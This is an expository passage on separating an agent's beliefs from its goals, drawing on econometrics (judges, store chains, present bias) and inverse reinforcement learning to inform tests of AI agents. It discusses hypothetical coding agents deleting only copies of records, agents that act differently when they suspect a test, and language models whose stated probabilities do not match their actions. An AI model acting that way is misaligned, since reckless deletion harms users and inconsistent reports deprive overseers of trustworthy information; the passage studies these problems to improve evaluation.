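When $w$ rises in equal steps, a linear reward also changes in equal steps. If the log odds of an action change in unequal steps, the unevenness must come from what the agent expects to happen later. Taking the difference of successive differences therefore removes the reward, as subtracting one period from the next did earlier. The observer can solve for the beliefs if $w$ takes at least two more values than $x$ and the agent's beliefs about the reference action are known in every state.

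### Whether an AI agent's beliefs stay fixed

A language model working through a long task is unlikely to meet the condition that beliefs stay the same, because the output of each command enters its context. After seeing two attempts fail, it will probably consider a third less likely to succeed. An and colleagues leave learning agents for future work.

A tester can avoid much of this problem by saving a conversation and restarting it many times from the same point, changing only the stated number of steps left. Every run then begins with the same evidence. But the number of steps may itself be evidence, since a user who allows only two more may think the job is nearly done. The agent may also care what happens to the server after its final step, in which case its last choice does not reveal its immediate rewards.

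Developers set the temperature at which a model samples its words, but they cannot infer from it alone how noisily the model chooses between deleting and asking, because the choice also depends on the reasoning the model writes first. Repeated runs may behave like different agents if the model takes the server for a test environment in some runs but not in others. An and colleagues show that an observer can separate these types of agent and estimate each type's beliefs and goals, provided that the number of types is known, the types are stable and the records are long enough.

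An AI agent's discount factor is also unknown. An and colleagues can recover it from the same $2J$ periods if they have a stronger anchor, which is knowing the agent's beliefs about the reference action in every state. How precisely a finite record can estimate such a quantity is a separate question.

### Parameters that a million agents do not pin down

Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, study agents with two kinds of impatience. Besides the ordinary discount factor $\delta$, a present-bias factor $b$ lowers the weight of every reward that is not immediate. Rewards one and two steps away have weights $b\delta$ and $b\delta^2$. The agents know that they will be impatient again later, and they have rational expectations about everything else.

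The exclusion restriction here is the assumption that there are two states in which an action has the same immediate reward but different future prospects. For example, when someone buys one brand of margarine, the price of a rival brand doesn't change the immediate reward from that purchase, but it may affect what they expect to pay in future. If the agent chooses differently in the two states, the difference must come from the weight it gives to the future.

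If the data cover only two periods, they identify the product $b\delta$ and nothing more. With three periods, the difference in log odds between the two states has the form

$$b\delta A+b\delta^2B+(b\delta)^2C,$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ are numbers that the observer can calculate. Only the middle term treats the two factors differently, and that is usually enough to identify them in principle.

Abbring and colleagues simulated a three-period case with $b=0.8$ and $\delta=0.5$, and recovered both values from the exact choice probabilities. When they instead used 100 simulated datasets of a million agents each, the estimates of the product $b\delta$ stayed near 0.4, but the estimates of $b$ and $\delta$ were spread along the curve $b=0.4/\delta$. Points on this curve can represent very different kinds of impatience. For example, $b=0.5$ and $\delta=0.8$ give a reward one step away the same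 weight as the original values do, 0.4, but give a reward two steps away a weight of 0.32 instead of 0.2.

Developers can run an AI system a million times, but in this example a million agents were too few to make up for weak evidence. Abbring and colleagues recommend looking for behaviour that only one of the explanations predicts. Someone with present bias may prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, yet prefer two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. They may also pay to restrict their own future choices. Testers of AI systems can apply the same advice by choosing situations in which a mistaken agent and a reckless one would act very differently, instead of collecting more situations in which they would act almost the same.

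### Beliefs about what others will do

Agents also have beliefs about each other. Suppose a restaurant chain is considering a new store, and competition from a rival would lower its profit. Its log odds of opening are

$$q(z)=g+d\,B(z),$$

where $g$ is the value of opening without competition, $d$ is the (negative) effect of competition, and $B(z)$ is the believed probability that the rival expands when it already has $z$ stores nearby. Economists usually assume that the firms are in equilibrium, which *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* defines as a set of strategies in which every firm does the best it can given the strategies of the others. The chain's beliefs about its rival are then correct.

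Aguirregabiria and Magesan (2020), in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games*, show that an exclusion restriction makes this assumption testable. They need a variable that affects what the rival does but has no direct effect on the firm's own profit. If $z$ is such a variable, $g$ and $d$ do not depend on it, and they cancel in the ratio

$$\frac{q(2)-q(0)}{q(1)-q(0)}=\frac{B(2)-B(0)}{B(1)-B(0)}.$$

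The left-hand side comes from the firm's own choices. If its beliefs are correct, the right-hand side must match the rival's actual behaviour. Here is an invented case:

| Rival's stores nearby | Rival actually expands | Firm's log odds of opening | Firm's belief, if the first two are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1.0 | 20% |
| 1 | 40% | 0.6 | 40% |
| 2 | 80% | 0.4 | 50% |

Correct beliefs would give a ratio of 3, but the firm's choices give 1.5, so its beliefs are wrong whatever competition costs it. If the observer also knows that the firm's beliefs are correct when the rival has zero or one stores, then $d=-2$, and the firm must believe the chance of expansion is 50% when the rival has two stores.

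The test misses some errors. A firm that halved every probability, and so believed they were 10%, 20% and 40%, would still produce a ratio of 3. An observer who assumed its beliefs were correct would conclude that competition costs it half as much as it really does. This is the same problem as with A and B, and only an anchor solves it.

*Identification of Firms' Beliefs in Structural Models of Market Competition* (Aguirregabiria, 2019) describes a real case involving McDonald's and Burger King in the early years of fast food in the United Kingdom. Burger King was much less likely to open a store where it already had some, but the number of McDonald's stores made almost no difference to its decision. McDonald's did respond to Burger King's stores. Standard equilibrium models of competing chains cannot explain this pattern. Burger King might have lost little from competition, or it might have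 misjudged where McDonald's would open stores.

An earlier version of *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games* sets out two assumptions that let store chains' choices separate their beliefs from their goals. The first, the exclusion restriction, was that a rival's network of stores in the previous year had no direct effect on a chain's profit. The second, the anchor, was that each chain had unbiased beliefs about markets close to its rival's existing network, while its beliefs about more distant markets were unrestricted. The estimates showed significant evidence of biased beliefs. Assuming unbiased beliefs everywhere made competition look considerably less harmful to profits than it was.

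Direct evidence about goals can replace an exclusion restriction. Aguirregabiria describes research by Hortaçsu and Puller, who used data on suppliers' costs to calculate the most profitable bids in the Texas electricity market. Large firms bid close to them, but small firms held back power that they could have sold at a profit. Traders told the researchers that small firms had weaker bidding departments, which suggests poor reasoning as much as false belief. In the British electricity market, bids varied widely in the first year after deregulation and settled down within three years. Demand and costs hardly changed, so the firms' incentives had stayed the same, and researchers studying that market concluded that the firms had been learning about each other.

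### Prediction mistakes and unusual preferences

In the studies described so far, economists had to estimate what the decision-maker believed. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) addresses the more modest question of whether any preferences, combined with accurate beliefs, can explain a set of decisions.

A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. Let $c_1$ be how bad the judge considers releasing a person who then fails to appear in court, and $c_0$ how bad the judge considers detaining a person who would have appeared. The judge should release a defendant if the judge believes the risk of failing to appear is below the threshold $c_0/(c_0+c_1)$. A harsh judge has a low threshold and a lenient judge a high one, without either being mistaken about the facts.

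Rambachan divides what is known about a defendant into characteristics $x_0$, which may affect the judge's preferences in any way at all, and characteristics $x_1$, which may affect only the judge's beliefs. For example, judges may be harsher towards one race, but a record of missed court dates matters to them only as evidence of risk. Defendants with the same $x_0$ then face the same threshold. Everyone the judge released was below it and everyone the judge detained was above it, so accurate beliefs require

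$$\max_{x_1}\mu_1(x_0,x_1)\le\min_{x_1}\bar\mu_0(x_0,x_1).$$

Here $\mu_1$ is the share of released defendants in a group who failed to appear, and $\bar\mu_0$ is the largest share of detained defendants in a group who could have failed to appear if released. If 30% of one released group failed to appear, and at most 20% of some detained group would have, no threshold fits the judge's decisions, because the judge has ranked the two groups in the wrong order. This holds even if the judge saw things in the courtroom that the records omit.

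Both assumptions are necessary. If every characteristic may affect preferences, each group can have its own threshold, and the judge's choices would contradict accurate beliefs only if the judge released the riskier defendants within a single group. If the unobserved outcomes can take any value, the judge may have known that every detained defendant would abscond.

New York's courts assign judges to cases almost at random within each court and shift, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. This makes it possible to put an upper limit on the missing outcomes. Suppose lenient judges release 90% of a group, and 12% of the whole group fail to appear. Even if the detained 10% would all have failed too, the total cannot exceed 22%. If a strict judge releases 60% of a similar group and 8% of the whole group fail to appear, then at most another 14% of the group would have failed if released,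 which is at most 35% of those detained.

Rambachan tested the 25 judges with the most cases from late 2008 to late 2013, who made 243,118 decisions in all. The records had far too many combinations of characteristics to compare one by one, so he trained a model on other judges' cases and sorted defendants into tenths by predicted risk. After a correction for multiple tests, these shares of the 25 judges failed:

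| What may affect a judge's preferences | Judges who made systematic prediction mistakes |
|---|---|
| No characteristic of the defendant | 24% |
| Race | 24% |
| Race and age | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 32% |

The last figure is surprising because allowing more characteristics to affect preferences should make decisions easier to explain. A likely reason is that the risk model and the groups also changed between versions.

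The judges who failed the test tended to underreact, meaning their beliefs differed too little between the safest and riskiest defendants. As with the two servers, their choices identify only the relative error. If the true risks are 80% and 20%, a judge who believes 67% and 33% has the same relative error as one who believes 75% and 43%.

A failed test shows that at least one assumption is false, and the exclusion restriction may be the false one. For example, a judge might predict risk accurately but feel sympathy for people with long records. Rambachan suggests defending the restriction with earlier research or with rules about what ought to matter, and checking how the results change under other restrictions. But rules are weak evidence when the question is whether a decision-maker follows them. If a developer forbids an AI system to care about some feature, the system may still care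 about it.

Whether a bad decision comes from mistaken beliefs or from goals affects the remedy. Rambachan estimated that an algorithm would do at least as well as these judges if it replaced them only where they made prediction mistakes. If it made all their decisions, it could do up to 25% worse, depending on the relative weight given to detention and missed court dates.

### A worked exclusion restriction for a coding agent

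Most features of a prompt can affect an AI agent's beliefs and its goals together, because a language model receives facts, instructions and hints about what people want in the same stream of text. Some features are more promising than others:

| Feature of the prompt | What it should change | How it might change something else |
|---|---|---|
| A matching copy listed on another server | Belief that the files are recoverable | The agent may suspect that a tester planted it |
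| The reviewer's workload | Belief that someone will catch an error | The agent may want to spare a busy reviewer |
| The name of a directory | Belief about what it contains | The agent may treat some names as permission |
| The user's statement that the records are valuable | How much the agent cares about losing them | It may suggest that there is no other copy |

Suppose a company has the logs of a coding agent that decided what to do with 2,000 old directories, all holding the same kind of customer records. Some have "backup" in their names. The exclusion restriction is that the name affects only the agent's belief that another copy exists, not how bad it would be to lose the records. The company knows from its archives which directories held the only copy, including those the agent left alone, so it has no missing outcomes, unlike a researcher who studies judges.

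| Name | Deleted | Only copies among these | Left alone | Only copies among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "backup" | 900 | 12% | 100 | 40% |
| Does not | 300 | 2% | 700 | 6% |

If the agent's beliefs are accurate, its threshold must be at least 12% to explain the deletions in the first row but at most 6% to explain the directories it left alone in the second, so no single threshold explains both. Under the exclusion restriction, the agent trusts the word "backup" too much, and recklessness can't explain the pattern because a reckless agent with accurate beliefs would have run high risks under either name.

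The agent's belief was wrong about the company's own servers, but it may have been quite reasonable given its training, if the word "backup" is usually accurate elsewhere. Passing the test would not have shown that the agent's beliefs were accurate either, since B, which underestimated every risk by the same factor, would have passed with the same record as A.

The restriction fails if the agent has learned to treat the name as permission. It may know that many directories called "backup" are the only copy, but consider a loss more excusable when someone else chose a misleading label. Its threshold could then be 25% for those directories and 4% for the others, which, combined with accurate beliefs, would fit every number in the table. In that case, telling the agent how often the label is wrong would not change what it deletes.

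The company could look for the same error using a feature the agent is less likely to misunderstand, such as whether a file with identical contents exists on another server. If the agent ranks the risks correctly when it has that information, and misranks them only when it relies on the name, the name may be affecting its goals. But the agent may instead understand file listings better than labels, and the logs would look the same in both cases.

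## What more environments reveal and what can be predicted in new ones

Logs of past behaviour cover only the situations an agent happened to meet, so a tester who can design new situations learns more. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) works out how much more for an agent that always takes the best action and whose reward depends only on the state it reaches.

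An agent's behaviour can leave its reward ambiguous in two ways. Representational unidentifiability arises because different rewards can lead to the same choices in every environment. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, changes no choice, so a tester can set the worst state to 0 and the best to 1. Nor can any experiment rule out that the agent values all states equally, because such an agent may behave in any way. Experimental unidentifiability arises because a single environment may not give the agent a chance to show a preference. Suppose an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like square y, which lies on the way. If the tester moves the walls so that y is 4 steps away and x is 11, and the agent now stops at y instead, it must care about both.

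A tester with complete control over the environment can remove all the experimental ambiguity. The tester finds the best state by having the agent choose between pairs of states, as in a knockout tournament, and finds the worst state the same way. In every other state, the agent chooses between staying put and a gamble that leads to the best state with probability $q$ and to the worst otherwise. If it starts to prefer the gamble when $q$ passes 0.6, the state is worth 0.6. One experiment can test many states at once, so about 30 experiments are enough to measure the rewards of 1,000 states to within 0.001.

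Nobody has that much control over a real agent's surroundings, so Amin and Singh also simulated a tester who could only build walls in a 10 × 10 maze. The largest reward was 10, and even the best estimate from a single maze was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square. Choosing a series of mazes, each meant to rule out as many reward functions as possible, was an effective way to find the rewards.

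*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) studies noisy agents whose rewards may depend on their actions as well as on the state. With $n$ states, behaviour in one environment leaves $n$ numbers undetermined, the agent's value for each state. If two agents with the same reward, or one agent at two times, act under different dynamics, there are $2n$ unknown values, but both sets must yield the same reward for every state and action. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is identified up to a constant exactly when these equations leave only one number undetermined. This condition is equivalent to the one Cao and colleagues had stated, but a computer can check it by calculating the rank of a matrix. The condition held in all 100 randomly generated cases with 18 states and 5 actions.

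In environments where part of the state changes regardless of what the agent does, the agent's behaviour can't reveal whether it values that part, however many of these environments are observed. For example, an agent that enjoys sunshine behaves exactly like one that doesn't, as long as neither can affect the weather. The difference would matter only if the agent gained some control over the weather.

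### When the agent misjudges the environments

These results assume that the agent knows how each environment works. A tester who sets a gamble at $q=0.6$ learns what a state is worth to the agent only if the agent also believes that $q$ is 0.6. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists the conditions that Amin and Singh's method needs, including full observability, optimal choice and perfect generalisation to new environments, and says that agents built on language models are unlikely to meet them.

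What goes wrong depends on whether the agent's errors carry over from one environment to the next. Suppose an agent values success at 10 and asking at 7, and places no value on proceeding in itself. The tester builds environments with different chances of success and, assuming the agent knows those chances, works out from its choices how much it values proceeding. The first two environments give two equations for the values the agent places on success and on proceeding in itself, and the third serves as a check.

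| | Agent knows the chances | Adds 0.2 to every chance | Halves every chance | Adds 0.2 in the second environment only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of proceeding, chance 0.3 | 3 | 5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Value of proceeding, chance 0.5 | 5 | 7 | 2.5 | 7 |
| Inferred liking for proceeding | 0 | 2 | 0 | −3 |
| Inferred worth of success | 10 | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| Predicted value, chance 0.6 | 6 | 8 | 3 | 9 |
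| Actual value, chance 0.6 | 6 | 8 | 3 | 6 |

An error that carries over from one environment to the next becomes part of the inferred reward. The agent that always adds 0.2 appears to like proceeding, and the one that halves every chance appears to care half as much about success. Both wrong rewards pass the check and would still pass it in a hundred more environments of the same kind. As with the optimistic agent, the mistake becomes apparent only when the agent learns the true odds.

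An error confined to one environment is easier to detect, because no single reward fits the agent's behaviour in all three. The tester still cannot tell which environment the agent misjudged. It may have been wrong about the second, or it may have been wrong about the third, if it believed the chance of success there was 0.45, dislikes proceeding and values success at 20.

Errors that carry over from one environment to the next are the more worrying kind for AI systems, because a model brings what it learned in training to every test. A model that believes every test server is a simulation where deletions do no harm will still believe this on the fiftieth server.

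### Inferring beliefs from known goals

If the tester knows the system's goals, they can infer its beliefs from its behaviour. Reddy and colleagues did this with people playing a computer game. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a general result about agents that can carry out many different instructions. A planner derives a policy from a goal and a world model, and IRL derives a goal from a policy and a world model. Richens and colleagues derive the world model, meaning the probability of each next state after each action, from a policy and known goals.

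The environment must have finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and transition probabilities that do not change over time. The agent sees the state and does not randomise. Each of its goals is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth at most $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance.

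Suppose a tester wants to know how likely a coding agent thinks a restart is to bring a server back up. The tester offers two tasks, and the agent's first action commits it to one of them. In the first task, the agent must restart the server ten times and have at most $k$ restarts succeed. In the second, more than $k$ must succeed. If the real chance is 0.7, more than 6 will succeed with probability 65% and more than 7 with probability 38%. A competent agent therefore chooses the second task when $k=6$ and the first when $k=7$. This switch shows that it expects about 7 successes in 10. More restarts give a finer estimate.

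The estimate $\hat P$ of a true transition probability $P$ satisfies

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P=0.5$ and an agent that may do only half as well as the best possible ($\delta=0.5$), the error is at most 0.1 at depth 101 and at most 0.01 at depth 10,001. The bound is much less useful for rare events. If $P$ is 0.001, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.006, six times the probability. An agent can therefore be good at long tasks and still be badly wrong about how likely a rare disaster is, and that is often the belief a developer most wants to know.

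In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues tested agents that failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not guarantee that the recovered models would be accurate. The models were still accurate on average, and they improved with depth at about the rate in the formula. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves a version of the theorem that requires only good average performance. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) recovered an accurate model from a simulated robot arm that had trained on just four target positions. It also found that more successful arms had more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between performance and model error.

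*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise or cannot see the whole state. For these agents, $\delta$ must be below one half, because an agent that chose between the two tasks by tossing a coin would achieve half the best result while revealing nothing. The paper also shows that simpler questions are enough for an agent that does not randomise. For example, if an optimal agent prefers betting on three successful restarts in a row to betting on one failure, but prefers betting on one failure to betting on four successful restarts in a row, it must put the chance of success between 0.68 and 0.72.

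The theorem requires goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent pursues only goals that its first action must achieve immediately, its policy puts no limits on what the transition probabilities could be.

As stated, the theorem recovers the truth about the environment, because an agent that succeeds at so many tasks cannot be far wrong about it. To study a mistaken agent, Richens and colleagues instead assume that the agent does nearly as well as possible when judged by its own world model, however it performs in reality. The same procedure then recovers that model, with the same error bound.

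This version works only if the agent is pursuing the goals it was given. An agent that likes to see restarts succeed might choose the right-hand task until $k=8$, and the tester would conclude that it was overconfident. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that when an agent falls well short on a set of goals, there is a false world model under which the same behaviour is close to optimal. A tester who assumes the agent has the goals it was given can therefore explain any disobedience as a mistake. Economists face the reverse problem when they assume what an agent believes, because they can then explain any mistake as a preference.

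### A known goal and correct beliefs may not be enough

Suppose the observer is sure of the agent's goal, and the agent was right about everything that happened in training. Its behaviour in a new environment may still be unpredictable, as Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show. They represent the agent's world model as a set of causal mechanisms and use three definitions:

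- An agent is grounded in an environment if its beliefs about the effects of each decision there match the actual effects.
- It is weakly predictable after a change if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because that decision is not the best one under any world model that fits the data.
- It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every decision but one.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1 and wants as many patients as possible to get well. There are five equally common types of patient, but neither the AI nor the observer can see who belongs to which. The AI is grounded, so it knows how often each treatment works at each level of blood pressure. It now has to treat people who also take a drug that keeps their blood pressure at a good level. Here are two world models that fit the same training data:

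| Patient type | Good blood pressure without the drug | Well in training | Well on the drug, first model | Well on the drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | with 1 | with 1 | with 1 |
| 2 | no | with 1 | with neither | with 0 |
| 3 | no | with 0 | with 1 | with 0 |
| 4 | yes | with either | with either | with either |
| 5 | no | with neither | with 1 | with 0 |
| **Share well with 0 / with 1** | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

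An AI with the first model will choose treatment 1 for patients on the drug, and an AI with the second will choose treatment 0. In training, both chose treatment 1. The models agree about what happened to every group of patients but disagree about the role blood pressure played, and nothing in the training data distinguished them.

Bellot and colleagues derive an exact test for whether the observer can rule out a decision. Patients whose blood pressure was already good are unaffected by the drug, so their results carry over. For everyone else, the observer assumes the worst about one treatment and the best about the other. If the first treatment still does better, the AI will not choose the other. In the example, treatment 1 certainly helps types 1 and 4, who make up 40% of patients. Treatment 0 certainly helps type 4 and might help the three types whose blood pressure was not good, for a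 total of at most 80%. Treatment 1 could therefore be worse by up to 40 percentage points. By the same reasoning, treatment 0 helps at least 20% and treatment 1 at most 100%, so treatment 0 could be worse by up to 80 points, and the observer can't rule out either treatment.

The test is easier to pass when the new condition was already common in training. Good blood pressure might be more common, for example, with each treatment working as often as before among those who had it. The observer could then rule out treatment 0 once more than two thirds of patients had good blood pressure without the drug. Experience of several environments can also narrow the range. If the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not what, the observer cannot predict its behaviour at all, however much training data the observer has.

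Looser assumptions widen the range. If the AI's beliefs about training may be off by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between distributions, the worst cases in the example become −0.55 and −0.88. If the AI pursues its own idea of health, and this agrees with the doctors' measure in at least 90% of the cases that the doctors' measure counts as healthy, the worst cases are −0.64 and −0.82. If there is no known link between the two ideas of health, the data don't rule out any outcome.

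Under the second model, the AI switches to treatment 0 for patients on the drug even though its goal hasn't changed and it has no false beliefs about the patients it was trained on. A doctor who saw the switch might suspect that the AI had stopped caring about the health of patients on the drug.

### Predictions that do not depend on the reward

Some predictions are the same under every reward function that fits the data. Economists call a prediction about a hypothetical change a counterfactual. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) works out which counterfactuals the data determine when the agents' rewards are unknown but their beliefs are assumed to be correct.

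An observer can predict how behaviour will change when an amount fixed in advance is added to the reward for an action, or when an action is removed, provided that the dynamics stay the same. The effects of percentage changes usually can't be predicted. Suppose a firm's record fits both an entry cost of 10 and an entry cost of 20 with other payoffs adjusted to match. A subsidy of 2 is the same under either explanation, but a subsidy of 20% is worth 2 under the first and 4 under the second. The effects of changes to the dynamics can't be predicted in general either, although an economist who knows enough about the form of the payoffs can predict some of them.

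Kalouptsidi and colleagues illustrate the difference with American farmland. An earlier model of farmers' planting decisions had set some of the costs of switching land use to zero, for lack of better information. They added data on land prices, estimated those costs and rejected the assumption. The two versions of the model still agreed about how planting would respond to a lasting change in crop returns, but they predicted responses in opposite directions to a rise in the cost of replanting, such as a fertiliser tax might cause. When a prediction is not identified, it may still be possible to limit its range, and *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, by Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, provides methods for calculating the limits.

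Rolland and colleagues give a matching condition for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Observations from some environments are enough to predict behaviour in a new one if watching an agent there would reveal nothing more about the reward. In a simulated grid with wind, observing four agents under different winds was enough to predict behaviour under any other wind, although the reward itself could never be identified.

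All these results take the agent's beliefs as known. If they are not, fewer predictions are safe. The eager agent has a liking of 3 for proceeding and puts the chance of success at 0.5, while the optimistic agent has no such liking and puts it at 0.8. This is how often each would proceed after various changes to a single decision:

| Change | Eager agent | Optimistic agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 73% |
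| Proceeding costs 1, whatever the outcome | 50% | 50% |
| Failure costs 2 | 50% | 65% |
| The real chance of success falls to 0.2 and the agent does not know | 73% | 73% |
| The real chance of success falls to 0.2 and the agent knows | 12% | 0.7% |
| The agent learns that the chance is 0.5 | 73% | 12% |

A developer who attaches a fixed penalty to an action can predict the penalty's effect on a single decision without knowing why the agent acts as it does. But the effect of a penalty that depends on the outcome varies with how likely the agent thinks that outcome is. The same goes for changes the agent notices in the dynamics and corrections to its beliefs. To predict any of these effects, the developer must first determine whether the agent's beliefs or its goals explain its behaviour.

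Over a longer task, even a fixed cost can make two agents that previously behaved identically respond slightly differently. Suppose each agent must incur the cost every day, and that this makes a working server worth 0.6 less from tomorrow and a broken one 0.1 less. An agent that gives the server a 0.8 chance of surviving today's work expects to lose 0.50 from tomorrow on, while one that gives it a 0.5 chance expects to lose 0.35. Removing an action can also make their responses differ, because it too may change the value of some future states.

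A new tax likewise changes people's expectations as well as their payoffs. To predict its effects, *Estimating Individual Responses when Tomorrow Matters* (2023) uses surveys that ask people what they expect, rather than inferring their beliefs from their choices.

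## Asking the system: stated probabilities and chosen comparisons

Manski's remedy for the ambiguity between expectations and preferences, which he set out in 2004, was to ask people what they expect and treat the answers as data. *Expectations Data in Structural Microeconomic Models* (Koşar and O'Dea, 2022) reviews the research that followed. The economist combines people's choices with their stated probabilities instead of assuming rational expectations, and has to assume only that the answers "faithfully describe persons' perceptions of their environments", even if those perceptions are inaccurate.

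If the eager agent and the optimistic agent, which both value proceeding at 8, honestly state their chances of success, the eager agent answers 0.5 and the optimistic agent 0.8. An observer who knows that success is worth 10 to each of them can multiply 10 by each stated chance, which gives 5 for the eager agent and 8 for the optimistic agent. Subtracting these from 8 leaves a liking for proceeding of 3 for the eager agent and 0 for the optimistic agent. If the observer does not know what success is worth, a second environment now helps, because the agent can state its chance of success there too.

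### Stated expectations in economics

The Health and Retirement Study, a large American survey, asks people for the percent chance that they will live to 75. Answers to questions like this have changed what economists conclude about preferences. According to Koşar and O'Dea, Wang found that smokers underestimate how much smoking shortens their lives. An economist who assumes smokers know the risk has to attribute their smoking to impatience, and so estimates that they are much less patient than their stated expectations imply. Few people buy annuities, which pay an income for life in return for a lump sum. O'Dea and Sturrock found that pessimism about survival was an important reason for this in England, since a fairly priced annuity looks like a bad bargain to someone who expects to die early.

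Stated beliefs can also reverse a policy recommendation. Kapor and colleagues surveyed families in an American school district whose admissions system rewarded strategic applications. The researchers calculated, using the families' own estimates of their chances of admission, that the district would do better with a system where families can simply list their true preferences. A planner who assumed the families knew the odds would have concluded the change would do harm.

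The answers are far from perfect data. Too many people say 0%, 50% or 100%, and an answer of 50% may be a rounded estimate or mean "I don't know". Some questions have no exact counterpart in an economist's model. When one survey asked migrants how long they wanted to live in Germany, the researchers had to assume that each reply was the median of the stays that migrant thought possible. A survey also records only current beliefs, so an economist who wants to predict behaviour under a new policy still needs an account of how beliefs would change.

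### Whether a model acts on the probability it states

A language model will produce a probability on request, but the number may have no connection to its decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) worked out how to check this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. Their example is a medical system that fails to ask a patient follow-up questions. It may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or its goals may include sparing the user the trouble of answering. A developer who could trust its stated probability would know which fault to correct.

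Rewarding the model for accurate forecasts would not help unless its goals were known, and Yamin and colleagues are unwilling to assume what they are. They therefore ask whether any nearly rational agent, whatever its goals, could hold the stated probabilities and still act as the model did.

Let $x$ be a patient's record, $\theta$ be 1 if the patient has a certain disease and 0 if not, and $p$ be the agent's probability that $\theta=1$. A nearly rational agent chooses the probabilities $q_a$ of its actions to maximise

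$$\sum_a q_a\big[(1-p)\,u(a,0)+p\,u(a,1)\big]-C(q),$$

where $C$ is a convex function that covers noise, caution or a reluctance to depart from some default. The logit rule is the special case in which $C$ is $-\sigma$ times the entropy.

Once we know such an agent's belief, also knowing its action doesn't help us predict whether the patient is ill. The record $x$ influences the action only through $p$, so the agent uses the same $q$ for every patient with the same $p$, and the action it draws from $q$ is unrelated to who is ill. A model fails this independence test if, among patients for whom it states 30%, the ones it diagnoses turn out to be ill more often than the ones it doesn't. In that case, it used information that its stated probability didn't reflect.

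There is also a monotonicity test. As $p$ rises, the agent's choices must shift towards actions that are relatively more valuable when the patient is ill. Let $d_a=u(a,1)-u(a,0)$, and let $q$ and $q'$ be the agent's choice probabilities at the beliefs $p$ and $p'$, with $p<p'$. Since the agent does at least as well with $q$ as with $q'$ when it believes $p$, and at least as well with $q'$ as with $q$ when it believes $p'$, we can write down two inequalities. Adding them cancels $C$ and leaves

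$$(p'-p)\sum_a (q'_a-q_a)\,d_a\ge 0.$$

The average of $d_a$ therefore cannot fall as the belief rises. The tester does not know the $d_a$, so the data pass if at least one set of values, not all the same, meets this condition.

Yamin and colleagues also prove a converse, that if the data pass both tests, some nearly rational agent that holds the stated beliefs would have produced them. A tester who has only the statements, the actions and the outcomes cannot learn anything more without assuming something about the agent's goals.

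The tests covered four medical settings. Two used patient data, on structural heart disease and diabetes, and two used probability networks built by a pediatrician, for fever and for crying. Each setting had 200 cases, with five repetitions. The model stated its probability in one conversation and acted in another, so the number could not influence the decision. It could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

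In all 16 combinations of model and setting, the model's action carried information about the patient that its stated probability lacked. Yamin and colleagues measured this extra information by predicting who was ill from the stated probability alone, then adding the action and recording how much the prediction error fell.

| Model | Average fall in prediction error | Settings (of 4) where choices clearly shifted with the stated belief |
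|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 3 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 |

The gaps were small for the stronger models. For DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the average was too imprecise to exclude zero. The setting mattered as much as the model. The average fall was 16.3% for heart disease and 2.1% for fever. Only Llama 4 Scout on the fever cases clearly failed the monotonicity test. The remaining six combinations were compatible with choices that sometimes stayed the same but never moved the wrong way.

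An agent could pass both tests perfectly while stating probabilities that differ from its real beliefs, because the tests use the stated probabilities only to sort cases into groups and put the groups in order. Agent B underestimates the odds of harm but minds harm more than agent A does. It could state the true risk every time and pass, because its real beliefs put the cases in the same order. The tester would then wrongly conclude that B has A's beliefs and goals. The results fit this reading of the tests, since the models still failed the independence test when Yamin and colleagues recalibrated the stated probabilities.

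### The ban on goals that depend on the case

Yamin and colleagues let the agent's utility depend on its action and on whether the patient is ill, but not on the patient's record. They explain that if utility could depend on the record, some reward would account for any behaviour without reference to beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann pair a similar reward with their greedy planner.

The restriction is reasonable, but it means that a failed test does not by itself show that a model conceals what it knows. Suppose a model states a 30% chance of illness for 100 old patients and 100 young ones, then decides whom to send for further tests:

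| | Patients | Actually ill | Sent for tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 100 | 40% | 80 |
| Young | 100 | 20% | 20 |

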